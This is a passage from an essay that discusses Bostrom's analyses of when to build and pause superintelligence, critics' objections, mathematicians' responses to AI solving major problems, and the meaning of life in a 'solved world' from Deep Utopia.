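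More importantly, Bostrom expects safety work to help most once researchers have the actual system to study, and then to slow as they run out of easy improvements. In one scenario, they reduce the risk by 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year, and 5% a year for the next five. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and brings it down to about 26%. He therefore suggests moving fast until the system exists and pausing briefly before its full release, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, people should even speed up the work that comes before the pause.

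He also replaces the fixed launch date with a rule for responding to safety tests. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to about three. The tests only help if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the system fails one.

### Whose lives count?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, as well as the interests of digital minds and other matters that Bostrom calls "arcane". On the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the paper also leaves out much of what existing people want. They may want the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand, and years of healthy life don't measure either wish. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis of extinction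 risk, which he had put off and which "might never get done".

Another commenter applied the model to earlier generations. Suppose an alchemist had offered everyone in the Middle Ages a 3% chance of living 1,400 years and a 97% chance of immediate extinction. Under the model, people with 40 years left should have accepted, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Nobody alive today would then have been born. Discounting or risk aversion would justify refusing this offer but not a somewhat better one, so the problem is that the model leaves out future people altogether.

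Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth and is only working out what follows from it. He added that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer the commenter's objection that most politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life. People can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care a lot about whether there are any.

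In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström instead objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom had told Kulveit that a patient can decide for herself and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. But unlike a patient who agrees to surgery, the people who launch a superintelligence also risk the lives of everyone who said no.

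Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for speeding up AI, and Bostrom admitted this was plausible. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of accelerating AI, soon praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration. Bostrom had written that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy.

### Bostrom on pausing

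Bostrom supports a short pause at the right moment, preferably one that the leading developer chooses for itself. That developer could use some of its lead for extra safety work and stay ahead. The pause would need no new government powers, and it would end when a competitor caught up. But by his own numbers, a pause of 1.3 years would outlast a lead of a few months, so the competitors would have to stop as well. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres were idle.

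Bostrom thinks a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could make it much safer, but doubts that commercial and national competition will allow one, according to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his 2026 interview on The Joe Rogan Experience. Many people in the industry describe the same problem. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

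Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to go much further. He thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Companies should therefore, in his view, pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Bostrom worries that a pause that comes too early will look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Chips and algorithms may also keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends. The disagreement depends partly on how much researchers can learn about safety before they have the final system. Bostrom assumes they will learn fastest once they have it, but he has no data because nobody has built such a system.

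Bostrom's greater worry is that a temporary pause could become permanent. A government moratorium could outlast its purpose, especially if it came from a political movement against AI, and a strictly enforced global ban would leave nowhere for development to continue. A pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares the builders to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. The people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer another delay, while older and sicker people died waiting.

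Competition would probably prevent an endless delay, because somebody would eventually go ahead. Bostrom thinks the danger of endless delay is greater when a single dominant project or an international body controls the timing. But only a developer with a large lead, or a body that can restrain all developers, could maintain a pause for as long as his model recommends.

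## What is left for people once machines do the inventing?

In chapter 15 of *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline", Bostrom argued that some of the research people do now may hardly be worth doing if a superintelligence will soon be better at it. He reasoned that a discovery makes information available earlier, so its value is what people gain from having the information sooner, which may be much less than the information itself is worth.

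Suppose a mathematician solves a famous problem in 2024 after ten years of work, and an AI system would have solved it in 2026 anyway. Her work has given the world the answer two years early. That could matter a lot if engineers were waiting for it or urgent research depended on it. Otherwise it makes little difference, however brilliant the proof. Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't. He calls the joke harsh but sees some truth in it, because a winner may have chosen a problem mainly for being famously hard.

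Bostrom conceded that some questions, such as the fundamental nature of reality, might be worth answering for their own sake. But people could postpone them for a while, and a superintelligence would answer them better. Research on how to make the transition safe couldn't wait, because an answer found afterwards would be useless. He therefore wanted talented people to work on safety and strategy first, and to avoid research that would speed up machine intelligence more than the means of controlling it.

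In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), the Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers describes how machines overtook his group's work. The group was trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people prove them. Language models then learned to do it without the group's insights, which removed one of the main reasons for the project. Gowers still thinks it worthwhile to understand how people find proofs, but by Bostrom's reasoning the project has lost much of its value.

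Grace asked in *Superintelligence 29*, the last of her reading-group notes, whether people who might win a Fields Medal should move into AI safety instead. One reader replied, "Why not actual fields medalists?" In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society took a small step in that direction by writing to the society's president about the existential risk from AI. Green (2026) argues in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see for themselves, perhaps better than other scientists, how worrying the speed of AI development is.

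### Can people delegate understanding?

Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists had just published a different account of what research is for, in their declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Three days earlier, on 8 September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a list of the hardest open questions in mathematics. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, calls this perhaps the most consequential week in the history of the subject.

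The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they regard solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good test of understanding because it almost always took new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. Supervisors also give students problems to train them. If a machine supplies the proof, nobody gets that training, and people learn the ideas only if someone works through what the machine did.

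Gowers gives an example from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes, and looked at the gaps between them. The gaps between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are 6 and 6. He found that repeatedly taking the gaps between nth powers always leads to the constant n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). Mathematicians already knew this, so his discovery made no information available sooner, and by Bostrom's measure it was worth nothing. But when he later studied the topic, he understood it much better because he had found the pattern himself.

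Gowers nevertheless refused to sign the declaration. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding, while others value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He didn't want to tell the problem-solvers, among whom he seems to count himself, that their temperament was wrong. They also have more to lose from AI, because nobody can be the first to solve a problem that a machine has already solved.

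People can delegate invention because the inventor can hand over the product. Anyone can cross a bridge without knowing why it stands up. But someone who wants to know why has to follow the explanation herself, whether it comes from an engineer or a machine. According to Leiden University (2026), Fields medallist Peter Scholze says the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics. If he is right, machines can't reach that goal without people.

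However, they might do nearly all the work towards it. Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) proposes that universities give people credit for "motivated explanations", roughly those that show why someone would think of each step, much as they have for proofs. But a machine may write better explanations too. The mathematician M. Levent Doğan, answering the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), asks why anyone should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but not at understanding them. If it becomes good at both, people's main role will be to learn from it.

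They might not need to study, either. The other respondent, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and anyone can now use satellites to find their longitude, which was once a great scientific problem. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) likewise predicts that fewer economists will carry their field's ways of thinking in their heads once AI gives them the right answer at the press of a button. He finds this disturbing but expects enormous benefits.

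Nguyen and Cowen give good reasons to think that people can get by without understanding. The medallists want understanding for its own sake, and anyone else who does still has to learn. In his latest book, Bostrom imagines a technology that would remove even that need to learn.

### The solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people have developed superintelligence safely and use it well. He isn't predicting this outcome, and he still worries about the risks. When Cuthbertson asked him in *AI and the meaning of life* whether the world was heading for utopia or dystopia, Bostrom answered, "We're moving towards both, rapidly," and said that things could still go catastrophically wrong first.

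If things go right, civilisation eventually reaches technological maturity, when its capabilities are close to the most that physical law allows. It can then do everything on the list in Bostrom's TED talk and much more. He calls the result a solved world, because no practical problem in it still needs human effort. People there live in what he calls a "post-instrumental" condition. They can do whatever they like, but nothing they do is useful, since a machine could do it better. They can also alter their own minds directly, and so choose what they know, want and enjoy.

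Losing paid work is the smaller problem. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom calls it "shallow redundancy" and thinks a good leisure culture could deal with it. Schools would teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation instead of preparing them for jobs. Wealth alone doesn't produce such a culture. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that by now people would work 15 hours a week, but Bostrom told Cuthbertson that people have mostly used their extra income to buy more things.

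"Deep redundancy" means that leisure, too, loses its practical purpose. People jog partly to get fit, but tiny robots could condition their bodies while they sleep. Parents look after their children partly because the children need it. If a machine could do it better, Bostrom writes, parents would slightly harm a child whenever they indulged in "DIY parenting".

A student plans to spend three years learning the mathematics of fluids. She wants to get a job, design better aircraft and understand how fluids move, and she enjoys studying. Once machines do all the paid work and design better aircraft than she could, she loses the first two reasons. She must still study to understand fluids, so her redundancy is only shallow. Then AI-directed brain editing arrives, and she can have that understanding by the next morning. Enjoyment is her only remaining reason to study, and she could edit her brain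 to give her that too, so the three years now seem pointless.

### What might survive

Bostrom has what he calls "five rings of defence" against this conclusion. For the student, they might work like this:

- **Pleasure.** Technology could safely make her feel better than anyone has ever felt, whatever she was doing.
- **Rich experience.** With an enhanced mind, she could appreciate the beauty of the mathematics more deeply than any mathematician alive today.
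- **Activity for its own sake.** She could spend her days working on problems because she values the activity, even though nobody needs the answers.
- **Adopted purposes.** She could set herself the goal of proving a theorem without brain editing or a machine's help. Climbers already do something similar when they walk up Everest instead of hiring a helicopter.
- **Ties to people and traditions.** A friend might want a proof that she had found herself, or her grandmother might have asked her to carry on the family's work. A machine can't do either in her place.

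Pleasure and rich experience could make her life very good, but they don't give her a reason to study, because she could have both without it. She would have a reason if she adopted the purpose of finding the proof by her own effort. Brain editing would be the quickest way to know the proof, but then she could no longer find it herself.

She could drop such a goal tomorrow and nothing would be lost, but other people can make it harder to drop. In one of Bostrom's examples, somebody pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a difference to someone. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, finds this gimmicky and thinks a more natural version would be a contest a whole community cares about, such as the World Cup.

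Bostrom also asks whether very long lives would become dull. A baby with its first toy xylophone, he suggests, gets more out of it than his audience will get from his lectures, because nearly everything is new to the baby. Adults have lost most of that novelty, and over thousands of years they might also use up the great works of art and the "human-accessible profound truths". Machines could keep making art, but there may be a limit to how much of it is really different, and Bostrom isn't sure what happens then. People could adjust their tastes to notice finer distinctions. Some pleasures also renew themselves, and he thinks a cup of tea on your 200th birthday may be as good as one you drank a century earlier. He compares a life without further growth to a kaleidoscope, in which the patterns keep changing although the rules stay the same.

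"The last invention" could also mean that discoveries eventually run out. This interpretation goes beyond Good and Bostrom's claim, which was that people could stop inventing while the machines carried on. If a civilisation at technological maturity can already do almost everything that physical law allows, there is little left for the machines to invent either. The faster they work, the sooner they reach that point. They could still invent games and songs, since physics doesn't limit how good a song can be. They would also never run out of theorems, though the remaining ones might be too long or too dull for people to care about.

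This makes Bostrom's 2014 advice to leave the great questions to a superintelligence look like a greater sacrifice. He called it "deferred gratification", which fits people who only want the answers, but those who want to discover them would lose the chance to be first. They could only rediscover what a machine had already found, as Gowers did with his cubes. Gowers valued his rediscovery, but he didn't know that anyone had made the discovery before. In a line from *Deep Utopia* that Cuthbertson quotes, Bostrom writes that people should ask about the best trajectory instead of the best state, and one might take this as a reason to leave some questions unanswered for a while.

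### What the reviewers doubt

Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never works out how much of one value would make up for the loss of another. The value most at risk is meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to aim at the good and produce some of it, and people in a solved world have nothing to add. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good, and he develops a theory of meaning on which that can be enough. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but says Bostrom doesn't defend it against its rivals.

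Bostrom can roughly compare this future with life today without exact weights. Disease, poverty and early death would be gone, so the lost meaning would have to matter a great deal to outweigh the gains. Alexander adds that most people aren't transforming society now and still live reasonably well. But none of this would persuade someone who thinks no amount of pleasure can replace being useful, and *Deep Utopia* offers such a person a rival theory without a strong reason to adopt it.

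Hammerton also expects many readers to wonder why they should care about such a remote problem. Bostrom's argument about deadlines gives them another reason to wonder, since a superintelligence could presumably work out what people should live for better than he can. Bostrom answers in the book that civilisation is approaching a critical juncture, where people will have to choose what kind of future they want. They might delegate some of that choice too. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, he discussed Yudkowsky's proposal to build a machine that does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. But its builders would still have to decide for themselves whose wishes to include before they built it.

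Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If scientists understood genes and training so well that they could predict exactly how much a weightlifter would lift in two years' time, her contests would have no suspense. The fact that people still enjoy chess although computers beat them doesn't answer Alexander, because the players don't know who will win. Bostrom mentions a better answer only briefly, which is to set aside zones without utopian technology. Organisers could ban enhancements and predictions there, and climbers could face real danger.

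If a climber seeking real danger falls into a crevasse and begs for help, rescuers can either save her, in which case she was never in much danger, or let her die when they could easily have saved her. Alexander suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, and asks whether the law should allow zones without one. He points out that people would still have to argue about such rules, and that Bostrom says very little about politics as a source of meaning. A superintelligence could advise them, but they might want to decide for themselves. Bostrom allowed for this in *Superintelligence* when he wrote that people might want the machine only as a safety net.

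Ginevra Davis objects in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare at technological maturity. She argues that people would change their bodies and minds if they could, so most inhabitants of such a world would not be human in any familiar sense. Her objection is slightly overstated, because one story in the book follows a foundation that must spend a fortune for the benefit of a space heater and gradually makes it intelligent. At the end, a character asks whether it would have been right to let the heater refuse. Bostrom also told Cuthbertson that he hopes people will think more broadly about the deep future, and Cuthbertson describes a utopia in which AI has its own chance of happiness. But the story doesn't explain what would make life good for a mind that never needed work, parents or tea. Davis is right that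 the five defences mostly start from what humans value now. That is reasonable if humans are the ones choosing what to become, though it leaves out minds that were never human.

Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and values are tied to work, through which people have traditionally realized themselves. How much people would lose depends on which part of work fulfills them. In a solved world, they could still use their abilities on something difficult, without a boss or a deadline. But they couldn't make something that other people depend on, because a machine could always make a better one. The closest they could come is making something for a friend who wants it because of who made it.
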